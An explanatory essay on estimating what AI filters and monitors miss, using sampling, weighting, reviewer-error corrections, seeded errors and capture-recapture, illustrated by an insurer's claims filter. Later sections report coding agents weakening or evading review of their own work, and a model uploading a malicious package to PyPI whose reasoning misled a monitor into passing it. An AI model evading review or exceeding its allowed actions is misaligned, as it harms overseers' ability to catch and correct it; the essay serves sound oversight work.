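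Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 article. An established dye for X-ray scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's risk, so the absence of reactions can't show that the new dye is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a similar warning about operations with no recorded complications.

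The upper limit shows how high the error rate could be, but it is a poor forecast of the actual rate. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-alarm rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%. A more realistic rate, based on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. The supposedly cautious figure had made a serious illness look less likely. Likewise, an insurer deciding how many reviewers to hire shouldn't assume that there are 2,940 missed errors to find.

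If a sample contains no errors after a year of finding around ten a month, the insurer should also compare it with the earlier samples. If the unflagged error rate were still 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors about once in 23,000 tries. The insurer should therefore check whether the list was incomplete or the reviewers were careless before concluding that the error rate has fallen.

Adding up several upper limits exaggerates the risk, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. Suppose the 1,000 clean claims came from five equally large regions, 200 from each. The limit for each region is 1.5%, or 2,940 missed errors, and the five limits add up to 14,700. It's very unlikely that all five regions had error rates that high and still produced clean samples. To calculate a limit for the whole country, the insurer should apply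 the rule to the 1,000 claims together.

### Rare, severe harms

The rule of three also shows how many claims people would have to read, without finding a single error, to support a stronger statement.

| To show a rate below | Clean draws needed | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000,000 | $30 million |

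The sample size in the last row is three times the number of claims in the month's pile. When a random audit of practical size finds no cases of a very rare harm, that doesn't show the harm isn't happening.

Suppose that once a month the AI system wrongly refuses urgent treatment, the filter doesn't flag the refusal, and the patient dies. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would have a 1 in 980 chance of including that claim. An insurer that repeated the audit every month would wait about 80 years, on average, to see one such case. To have a 95% chance of catching it in a given month, people would have to read 931,000 claims.

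The insurer can narrow the set of cases that people review. If only refusals of urgent treatment can kill someone, and there are 3,000 of those a month, people can read them all for $30,000. This works only when someone can predict which kinds of cases could contain the harm.

### Reading some claims more heavily than others

With a plain random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on claims that are very unlikely to be wrong. The insurer might instead draw 500 of the 80,000 unflagged claims that scored near the threshold and 500 of the other 900,000. The two groups then need different weights, because each sampled claim represents 160 claims in the first group and 1,800 in the second.

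| Unflagged claims | Number | Read | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Far below it | 900,000 | 500 | 1,800 | 3 | 5,400 |
| Total | 980,000 | 1,000 | | 33 | 10,200 |

The estimate of 10,200 is close to the true 9,800. Someone who ignored the weights would see 33 errors in 1,000 claims, apply 3.3% to the whole pile and report about 32,000.

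Statisticians call this calculation the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It gives each error found a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability, π, and adds up the weights:

Estimated errors = sum of 1 ÷ π over the errors found

An error in the far group has a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering the sample and counts as 1,800 errors when it does, so it counts as exactly one on average across all the samples the computer might have drawn. An error in the near group also counts as one on average, so the estimated total is right on average, though a single sample may be well off. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, remark that the idea behind this weighting looks surprisingly simple in hindsight. It established that samplers may give cases unequal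 chances of selection, as long as they know each chance and none is zero.

The estimate leaves out any case that had no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. Such cases are easy to create by accident. Suppose the insurer samples claims in proportion to the money it paid, because large overpayments cost more. A claim that the AI system refused outright has a payment of zero and would never enter the sample, so the audit would miss every wrongful refusal. The insurer can solve this by adding a small fixed amount to every claim's weight in the draw.

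Heavier sampling near the threshold doesn't always make the total more precise. In the example, three errors found in the far group account for more than half of the estimate, and they are compatible with anything from about 1,100 to 15,700 errors in that group. The even split is only about as precise as a plain sample of 1,000. The insurer could measure the total better by reading roughly 220 near claims and 780 far ones, which would cut the margin of error by about an eighth. But the even split turns up 33 errors, where a plain sample would find about 10, and each one may help staff discover a cause.

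### How online platforms sample

Social platforms have the insurer's problem on a much larger scale, and several publish estimates based on random samples. They usually count views instead of posts, because a harmful post does more damage when more people see it.

YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett reviewed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Google, which owns YouTube, paid for the review. According to Barnett, YouTube uses a classifier's scores to divide views into four risk groups and puts views of videos with no score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. It draws thousands of views a day from the five groups, and trained people judge the videos. It adjusts each group's sample size daily, using the violation rates from the previous 90 days.

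For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube put the rate at 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Sampling has to run for some time to reach that precision. In Barnett's worked example, where the true rate is 0.2%, one day's sample of 4,000 views gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, half the rate. Barnett approved of the method but had no access to YouTube's data or code, and did not assess how well its reviewers judged the videos. The rate also depends on the rules reviewers apply. It rose slightly when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

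Meta has people label random samples of views on Facebook and Instagram, sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. For very rare violations, it gives only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000. The parts of the two services that it samples account for over 90% of views. Private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct have no chance of being sampled, so Meta's published rates don't apply to them.

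Pinterest goes further in using its filter's scores to direct the sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily draw in which each item's chance depends on this weight:

Weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring item a chance of being drawn. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they stay in the draw. For the three policies that Dobi and colleagues report on, the share of violations in the sample is 6 to 11 times the share in a sample based on views alone. An AI model labels the 10,000 to 100,000 items drawn each day for a policy. People check a random part of its work, so only that part is a random audit in the strict sense.

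An audit of what the filter misses can rely on the filter's own scores because the weights correct for the scores' mistakes. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the true rate. When they made the risk scores much less accurate, the interval around the estimate became up to 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average.

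Favoring high-scoring items in the draw improves the estimate only up to a point. Using the plain risk score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the draw on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring items that happen to enter the sample then carry very large weights.

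### A live audit stream

An organisation can also sample cases as they pass, instead of waiting until the end of the month. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, also at Pinterest, in *PINSIEVE*. An AI model scores items that simpler filters couldn't settle. Items that score above a threshold go to people. The rest pass automatically, but an audit sends some of them to people too. The system records each item's score, the model version and the item's chance of being audited.

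With those records, Pinterest can estimate the filter's miss rate, which is 100% minus recall:

Miss rate = (total weight of errors among passed items) ÷ (total weight of all errors found)

People read every claim the insurer's filter flagged, so each of the 5,000 errors found there has a weight of 1. Each of the 10 errors in the plain random sample of unflagged claims has a weight of 980, so together they represent an estimated 9,800 errors. The estimated miss rate is 9,800 ÷ (5,000 + 9,800), or 66%.

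Pinterest's new model passed 42% of these items, up from 20% under the previous one, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly. Without the audit, Pinterest could not have told this improvement from a filter that let more errors through. The estimate covers only the items that the simpler filters left unresolved, so it excludes any errors those filters had already passed. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights so that no single case dominates the result. An error with a capped weight counts for fewer errors than it represents, which tends to make the estimated miss rate too low.

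The insurer could sample from a live stream, giving each unflagged claim a 1 in 980 chance of an audit at the moment the filter passes it. People would read about 33 claims a day. If a software update tripled the unflagged error rate to 3%, they could expect to find about 14 errors in two weeks instead of about 5. With a monthly draw, the insurer might not learn of the change for weeks. The draw has to be unpredictable, because anyone who knew which claims would be audited could take more care with those.

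### Objections about scale and privacy

AI companies have reasons not to read unflagged traffic. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues on Anthropic's safeguards team wrote that human review of it "poses potential privacy concerns" and is "impractical due to the scale of modern AI deployments". They were writing about customers who have Claude operate a computer for them.

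A company with too much traffic to read in full can still read a random sample, because the sample needn't grow with the traffic. YouTube's reviewers judge thousands of views a day. A long agent transcript takes more work than most videos, so an AI company would probably read fewer. Suppose Anthropic added 50 random unflagged transcripts a week to the 50 flagged ones that people already read from its internal traffic. If reviewers found no errors in the 2,600 transcripts sampled in a year, Anthropic could say that the error rate among unflagged transcripts was probably below 0.12%. With 50 million transcripts a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 60,000 bad ones a week. Such an audit would expose a common failure that the monitors don't recognise, but it would be nearly useless for finding a rare one.

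Privacy is the more serious objection, because a random draw, unlike a flag, gives the company no reason to suspect the customers whose conversations it reads. But false alarms already expose many innocent customers. The insurer's staff read 15,000 correct claims a month because the filter flagged them, and a random audit of 1,000 claims would add about 990 correct ones.

Companies can also limit what an audit reveals about users. At Pinterest, the people and models labelling the sample see content without user identities, their labels never lead to action against a user, and the company limits who can access the records and how long it keeps them. Removing names protects chatbot customers less, because the text of a conversation may still identify them. A company auditing chatbot conversations could ask customers for consent or start with its own internal traffic.

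Leaving out customers who refuse review can make the estimate of missed errors too low, even if there are few of them. If 2% of the insurer's unflagged claims were off limits, a 1% error rate among the rest would mean about 9,600 missed errors. In the worst case, all 19,600 excluded claims would also be wrong, bringing the total to about 29,200. The insurer should therefore report how many claims it left out.

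Sumers and colleagues instead use an AI model to summarise each interaction, then summarise all of a user's summaries and rate the potential harm. People review the users with the worst ratings. This method can catch harms that a classifier trained on known harms might miss. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. When a summary suggests a violation, reviewers read the prompts it cites and a random sample of prompts. But the sample comes only from users the model singled out, so reviewers can't use it to estimate how many harmful users the model missed.

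The team compared some summaries with the original interactions, including some from real customers, and judged 96% of those summaries accurate enough to assess harm. Anthropic's rules therefore allowed people to read some customers' prompts. If reviewers made the same comparison for a small random sample of users whom the model had rated harmless, Anthropic could estimate how many harmful users the model had missed.

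### From the estimate to a decision

The insurer should decide in advance what each result would lead it to do, because after the draw it will be tempting to explain away a bad one. At the costs assumed earlier, reading a group of claims pays for itself if more than 2% of them are wrong. That suggests the following rules:

| Result of the audit | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 2% | Leaves the other claims unread and keeps auditing |
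| The interval includes 2% | Draws a second sample of a size fixed beforehand |
| The whole interval is above 2% | Lowers the threshold so that people read these claims, or corrects the AI system |
| People find a severe error | Investigates at once and searches for others with the same cause |

The plain sample's interval of 0.5% to 1.8% falls under the first rule, but the rules are more useful when the insurer applies them to each group separately. In the weighted sample, the 30 errors among 500 near claims give an interval of about 4% to 8.5%, so people should read that group. The 3 errors among 500 far claims give an interval of 0.1% to 1.7%, so that group can stay unread.

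The rule on severe errors applies even if the sample contains only one. A single severe error in a simple random sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of about 980 among the unflagged cases. The true number could be as low as 25 or as high as 5,400, but even 25 would justify an investigation.

In a report to a board or a regulator, the insurer could put the result like this:

> In September the AI system settled 1,000,000 claims. The filter scanned all of them and flagged 20,000 (2%). People read every flagged claim and found 5,000 errors. They also read 1,000 of the 980,000 unflagged claims, drawn at random with equal chances, and found 10 errors, none of them severe. We estimate that the filter missed 9,800 errors (95% interval: 4,700 to 17,900) and caught 34% of all errors (22% to 52%). A sample of this size cannot rule out severe errors in up to 0.3% of unflagged claims.

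If the sample contained no errors, we would estimate that the filter probably missed fewer than 2,940 errors and caught at least 63% of the total.

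## Judging the sampled cases correctly

The estimates from the insurer's random audit assumed that reviewers judged every sampled claim correctly. Suppose the sample of 1,000 unflagged claims contains 10 errors but the reviewers notice only 7. The insurer would then estimate 6,860 missed errors instead of 9,800, and put the filter's recall at 42% instead of 34%. Careless reviewing makes the filter look better than it is, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

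### Why people miss rare errors

Someone who reads unflagged claims finds an error in about one of every hundred, and people are bad at spotting things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

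Experts, too, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a separate session. According to a news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary work but only 12% in the separate session, where half the scans showed cancer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport screeners also miss rare targets.

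The rarest kinds of target are the hardest to catch. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

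Haste may explain some of this, since people who nearly always answer "nothing there" can press the button before they have finished looking. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that no target was there, but their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably get worse. This is fairly hopeful, because an organisation can change what its reviewers expect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

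The effect was stronger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, but audit reviewers seldom get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues explain that without it, people in some sorting tasks make the opposite error, widening their definition of a target as examples become scarce. A reviewer who has read 200 sound claims in a row might start to fault trivial things. An organisation therefore has to test its reviewers rather than assume that they undercount errors.

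There is less evidence about people who review AI output, but it isn't encouraging. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. Reviewers in an audit should therefore give their own verdict before they see what any AI system concluded, and faulting a claim should take no more clicks than passing it.

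Asking several people to vote may not help, because they all expect the same thing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three voters each have an independent 49% chance of catching a cancerous cell, their majority has only a 48.5% chance. Voting reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common, because the average student then caught more than half of them.

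### Mixing unflagged cases into the flagged queue

The insurer can change what its reviewers expect by putting the sampled claims into the flagged queue without marking them. Reviewers who read the 1,000 sampled claims separately would find about 1% of them wrong. If the insurer shuffles them into the 20,000 flagged claims, 5,010 of the 21,000 are wrong, or 24%, and the reviewers cannot tell which claims the filter passed.

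This works only if reviewers can't tell sampled claims from flagged ones. Reviewers normally see why the filter flagged a claim, so they would recognise a sampled one by the missing reason. A sampled claim may also show that the insurer has already paid it. A practical compromise is to put the 1,000 sampled claims in a separate queue with 1,000 randomly chosen flagged ones, and hide the filter's scores and reasons and the payment status for all of them. About 13% of the claims in that queue would be wrong. Reviewers could still see the filter's reasons for the other 19,000 flagged claims.

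Experiments suggest that mixing helps, up to a point. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. When they scattered 50 extra screens that all contained a T among 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens and raised no more false alarms. Later tests suggested that the extra screens helped by making Ts seem more common, not by giving students feedback. Epping and colleagues also found that people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their practice cases were cancerous than when a fifth were.

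But when Becker and colleagues had students look for two kinds of target, the extra screens mostly helped them find the kind that appeared often on those screens. The flagged queue contains the kinds of error the filter detects, while a random audit is meant to reveal the kinds it misses. Mixing flagged cases into the audit may therefore keep reviewers alert for familiar errors without helping them much with unfamiliar ones.

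Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work, bursts of cases with many targets improved detection but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task was no better than having two people screen everything. Still, mixing sampled claims with flagged ones adds little work when people are going to read the flagged claims anyway. It also stops reviewers from being lenient with claims they know the filter has passed.

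### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Lawyers in the United States have a detailed procedure for blind mixing. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. A large company may have millions of documents, and its lawyers may let software exclude most of them unread. The other side then wants to know how many relevant documents the software excluded.

US magistrate judge Gilbert (2018) ordered the parties in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a competition case against chicken producers, to test this by drawing random samples from three groups.

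| Pile | Documents sampled | The insurer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as relevant | 500 | Flagged claims that reviewers found wrong |
| Rejected by a person | 500 | Flagged claims that reviewers cleared |
| Excluded by software, unread | 2,000 | Unflagged claims |

A party whose staff had read everything would have no third pile and would take 2,500 documents from the second. The party combines its samples into one set of 3,000. A lawyer who knows the case then judges each document without being told which pile it came from or what anyone decided about it before. To estimate how many relevant documents a pile contains, the party multiplies the size of the pile by the share of its sample that the lawyer judged relevant. The order then calculates recall like this:

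Recall ≈ relevant documents accepted ÷ (relevant documents accepted + wrongly rejected + excluded unread)

An invented case has 100,000 accepted documents, 300,000 rejected and 2 million excluded. The lawyer finds 450 relevant documents in the first sample, 20 in the second and 18 in the third.

| Pile | Size | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
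| Rejected | 300,000 | 20 of 500 | 12,000 |
| Excluded | 2,000,000 | 18 of 2,000 | 18,000 |

Recall is 90,000 ÷ 120,000, or 75%. Fewer than 1% of the sampled excluded documents are relevant, but 16% of the mixed set is, so the lawyer has a reason to keep looking. Sampling error in the third sample alone could move the estimate to anywhere from about 69% to 80%.

Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove that the review was good. The parties also have to consider what the missed documents contain, since one important memo may matter more than hundreds of duplicates. The insurer should likewise consider how much its missed errors matter.

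The second pile is a useful addition to the insurer's audit because the insurer has so far assumed that the 15,000 flagged claims its reviewers cleared were all correct. If a blind second reading of 500 of them found 10 errors, the reviewers would have missed about 300 errors in all that the filter had flagged.

The protocol still relies on the judgement of one lawyer, who works for the side handing over the documents and may have taken part in the original review. That side must give its opponent copies of any relevant documents the lawyer finds in the test, unless they are legally privileged, but it needn't hand over those the lawyer judged irrelevant. The opponent therefore can't check whether any of those were relevant. An insurer that wants outsiders to trust its audit could let them re-read a random selection of the sampled claims that its reviewers passed.

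### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

If the insurer knows how often its reviewers go wrong, it can correct for it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose reviewers catch a share *s* of the real errors and wrongly fault a share *f* of the sound claims. If the true error rate is *p*, they will report:

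Reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With a true rate of 1%, reviewers who catch 70% of errors and wrongly fault 0.5% of sound claims report 0.7% + 0.495% = 1.195%. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

True rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f) = (1.195% − 0.5%) ÷ (70% − 0.5%) = 1%

The uncorrected 1.195% is close to the true rate only because the reviewers' two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. About 5 of every 12 claims they fault are sound, and they miss 3 real errors for every 7 they catch.

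The correction becomes unstable when errors are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. This table shows what happens if the insurer's figure for *f* is wrong by 0.2 percentage points.

| True error rate | Reported rate | Corrected with f = 0.3% | With f = 0.5% (right) | With f = 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.45% | 10.3% | 10% | 9.7% |
| 1% | 1.195% | 1.28% | 1% | 0.71% |
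| 0.1% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 0.1% | −0.19% |

A negative error rate is impossible, so the bottom row is useless unless the insurer knows *f* very precisely, which requires reviewing many claims. If reviewers wrongly fault 5 of 1,000 claims known to be sound, the 95% interval for *f* runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.5%, or between 500 and 14,500 missed errors, before accounting for sampling error in the audit. With an audit sample of 1,000, sampling error alone produces a corrected rate of zero or less in about one audit in 50.

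A better approach is to remove the false alarms first by having a senior reviewer recheck the 12 or so claims that reviewers faulted and clear the sound ones. About 7 real errors remain, and dividing by the 70% catch rate gives 10 in 1,000. If the catch rate is really 60% or 80%, the true rate is 1.2% or 0.9%, so a mistake in *s* distorts the estimate much less than a mistake in *f*.

The insurer can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors, but only under realistic conditions. Suppose its reviewers behave like the people in the tool experiment, who caught 93% of targets when half the images contained a target and 70% when 1% did. If the insurer measures the catch rate in a training exercise where half the claims are wrong, it will divide by 93% rather than 70% and report about 7,400 missed errors instead of 9,800.

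### An AI grader on many cases, people on a few

People are too slow to read all 980,000 unflagged claims, but an AI model might manage it. The insurer could have such a grader judge every claim, have people judge a random few, and use the people's verdicts to correct the grader's. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference. For an error rate, it amounts to:

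Corrected rate = grader's rate on all claims + (people's rate − grader's rate, both on the random sample)

If people judge the sampled cases correctly, the corrected rate is right on average even when the grader is poor, though a poor grader makes it less precise. Suppose people read 10,000 random unflagged claims and find 100 errors, and the insurer compares two graders.

| | Good grader | Noisy grader |
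|---|---|---|
| Errors it reports among all 980,000 claims | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| Real errors it passes in the sample | 10 | 30 |
| Sound claims it faults in the sample | 10 | 130 |
| Corrected estimate of missed errors | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Margin of error with the grader | ± 860 | ± 2,400 |
| Margin of error from the people alone | ± 1,900 | ± 1,900 |

Without the good grader, people would have to read about five times as many claims to get the same precision. The insurer would be better off ignoring the noisy one, even though it agrees with people on 98.4% of claims. When errors are rare, this basic method helps only if the grader disagrees with people less often than errors occur, which here means on fewer than about 1% of claims. A later version, PPI++, gives a noisy grader less weight. It would cut the second margin to about 1,700, slightly smaller than the margin from people alone.

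Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method doesn't assume that the grader makes mistakes at a rate measured elsewhere, because people check the grader on a random sample of the same claims it is judging. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows why that matters. He had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the adverts it flagged would have made it look very reliable. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught, because it tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advert, and better-paid jobs have longer adverts. The labels therefore understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, an error that adding more adverts would not have fixed.

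Some researchers correct AI labels by assuming that a model misses about as many cases as it wrongly flags. Farahat tested that assumption on the same adverts. It held for an older model trained for the task, which had about 2,700 false alarms and 2,500 misses, but not for his language model, which had about 300 false alarms and 2,600 misses. He could only find this out by reading adverts the model had passed, which he also did blind. When a reader could see the salary, decisions about which jobs were remote seemed to follow pay more closely, though the evidence for that was weak. This is a reason for the insurer to hide how much a claim cost until the reviewer has judged it.

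AI graders also have weaknesses that prompting doesn't seem to fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI judges were especially likely to overlook things missing from a clinical note. It tested five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and more votes, and none made detection good enough to use. The doctors in the planted-error study missed omissions and factual errors at similar rates. So people can catch some errors that an AI grader can't, but the correction is only as accurate as their verdicts.

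An AI reviewer's expectations can also affect how carefully it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written financial summaries against company accounts, and it looked up more figures when it was told that errors were more common. An insurer may therefore get a less careful check if it tells its grader "these claims have already passed the filter", so it should leave that out of the prompt.

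### Double-checking only the positives

People have far fewer claims to check if they see only the ones that the grader faults, but the reported error rate can then be too low. Of the 19,600 claims that the noisy grader faulted, 6,860 were really wrong. If people recheck all 19,600 and judge every one correctly, the reported error rate drops from 2%, which was twice the true rate of 1%, to 0.7%.

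This kind of check is review by exception again, with the grader as the filter. It can only lower the reported error rate, because nobody looks at the 2,940 errors the grader passed. The insurer can fix this by also having people read a random sample of the 960,400 claims the grader passed. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 15 errors, which implies roughly 2,900 among all the passed claims.

In 2026, researchers used a one-sided check to measure misconduct in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One AI model judged the sessions, and a second tried to overturn any case the first had marked as severe. The researchers reported that agents had seriously weakened or evaded the review of their own work in about 1.9% of sessions. They had told the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear, which helps avoid false accusations but also lowers the measured rate. They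 acknowledged that it was hard to spot agents that misled users by leaving something out.

They also compared the judge with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand. This could reveal some of the judge's misses, and they used it to improve the judge's instructions, but not to correct the published rate. A small set couldn't have corrected the rate well anyway, since 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases. If they had read 300 random sessions that the judge had passed and found no severe cases, they could have said the true rate was probably below about 2.9%.

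## What can stand in for a random sample

Some organisations can't read random unflagged cases because of privacy rules or because customers refuse. Others worry about a harm so rare that a random audit would almost never include it, like the insurer's monthly wrongful refusal of urgent treatment. Both can instead plant known errors, run a second detector, search old records again using broader criteria, or wait for complaints and later outcomes. Any of these methods can reveal misses, but estimating the total number of misses from them requires assumptions that a random sample wouldn't need.

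### Seeded errors

Suppose the insurer's staff write 200 faulty claim decisions, mix them into the month's work and remove them before any payments go out. The filter flags 180 of them, so its recall for errors like these is 90% (95% interval: 85% to 94%). People found 5,000 real errors that month, and dividing by 90% gives an estimated total of about 5,560.

The true total is 14,800. The staff planted kinds of errors they already knew about, but most of the real misses were of kinds nobody had thought of. Planting 2,000 errors instead of 200 would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong.

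Seeding works better for the urgent refusals, because people can describe exactly what they fear. A random audit would take about 80 years to find one, but the insurer could plant 50 and know within days how many the filter catches. This measures the filter's recall. It doesn't measure how often real refusals happen, but it helps set an upper limit. If the filter catches 90% of the planted refusals and people find no real ones in a month, the true rate is probably below 3.3 a month (3 ÷ 90%), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This holds only if the real refusals resemble the planted ones.

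*To Err Is Human* (2025) used seeding to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI research. The system flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. The researchers also inserted 90 mistakes, and the system caught 60% of those.

| Kind of injected mistake | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Formulas | 66.7% |
| Tables and figures | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
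| Cross-references | 53.8% |

If real mistakes were as easy to catch as the injected ones, the 60 papers would contain about 440 mistakes. The estimate would be about 390 if they were all as easy to catch as the formula mistakes, and about 490 if they were all as hard to catch as the cross-reference mistakes. A measurement that someone recorded wrongly in the lab belongs to none of the four kinds, so the test can't show how many of those there are.

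### Where to plant them

Pistillo and colleagues point out that regulators in other fields already require tests like this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

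A projected weapon tests the person at the screen, but not whether the machine would have shown a real weapon clearly. A laboratory sample tests the equipment as well as the staff. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do something closer to the laboratory test by seeding flaws across all AI agent activity, including any that the monitors don't reach. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already seeded failures into real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review miss, but this tested only the automated review.

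An invented company shows why the rest matters. It plants 1,000 faults across its agents' work and follows them through.

| Stage | Faults remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 1,000 |
| Scanned by the monitor | 900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 720 |
| Sent to a person after automated filtering | 360 |
| Recognised by that person | 270 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 80% of the faults it scans, but people recognise only 27% of those planted. The biggest loss comes from the automated filtering between the monitor and the reviewers. A company would have to spread such a test over time, since 360 planted faults would fill more than seven weeks of human review at Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week.

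Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests plausibly overstate detection in real use, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted faults also make errors more common in the queue, which tends to make reviewers more alert even when they don't suspect a test.

Anthropic found a more basic weakness when it examined how its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later ran the transcript through its offline monitor, which checks activity after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify them as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

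Synthetic attacks in which an AI plainly intends harm would probably not have exposed this weakness. Now that Anthropic knows about it, the company can plant similar cases. Any organisation should turn the real failures its filter missed into planted test cases, though these will still lag behind new kinds of failure.

### A second detector

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then catching another batch. If 40% of the second batch have tags, they infer that they tagged about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of errors.

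Suppose the insurer runs a second, unrelated check on all its claims. After people have confirmed the findings, the filter has found 5,000 errors, the second check has found 3,000, and 2,000 are common to both. The second check therefore caught 40% of the errors that the filter caught. If it catches 40% of all errors, its 3,000 finds imply a total of 7,500:

Estimated total = filter's finds × second check's finds ÷ finds in common

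Estimated total = 5,000 × 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 7,500

The two checks found 6,000 different errors between them, so the insurer would conclude that both had missed another 1,500. They had actually missed 8,800. The second check caught 40% of the errors the filter had found but only about 10% of those it had missed (1,000 of 9,800). The estimate was too low because the two checks tended to catch, and miss, the same kinds of error.

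The formula assumes the two checks are independent, meaning that the second check is as likely to catch an error the filter misses as one the filter finds. If they had been independent, only about 1,014 errors would have been caught by both, and the estimate would have been right. The next table keeps the true number of errors and the number each check finds the same, and changes only the correlation between the two checks across the real errors. The correlation is 0 when the checks are independent and higher when they tend to catch and miss the same errors.

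| Correlation | Errors in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
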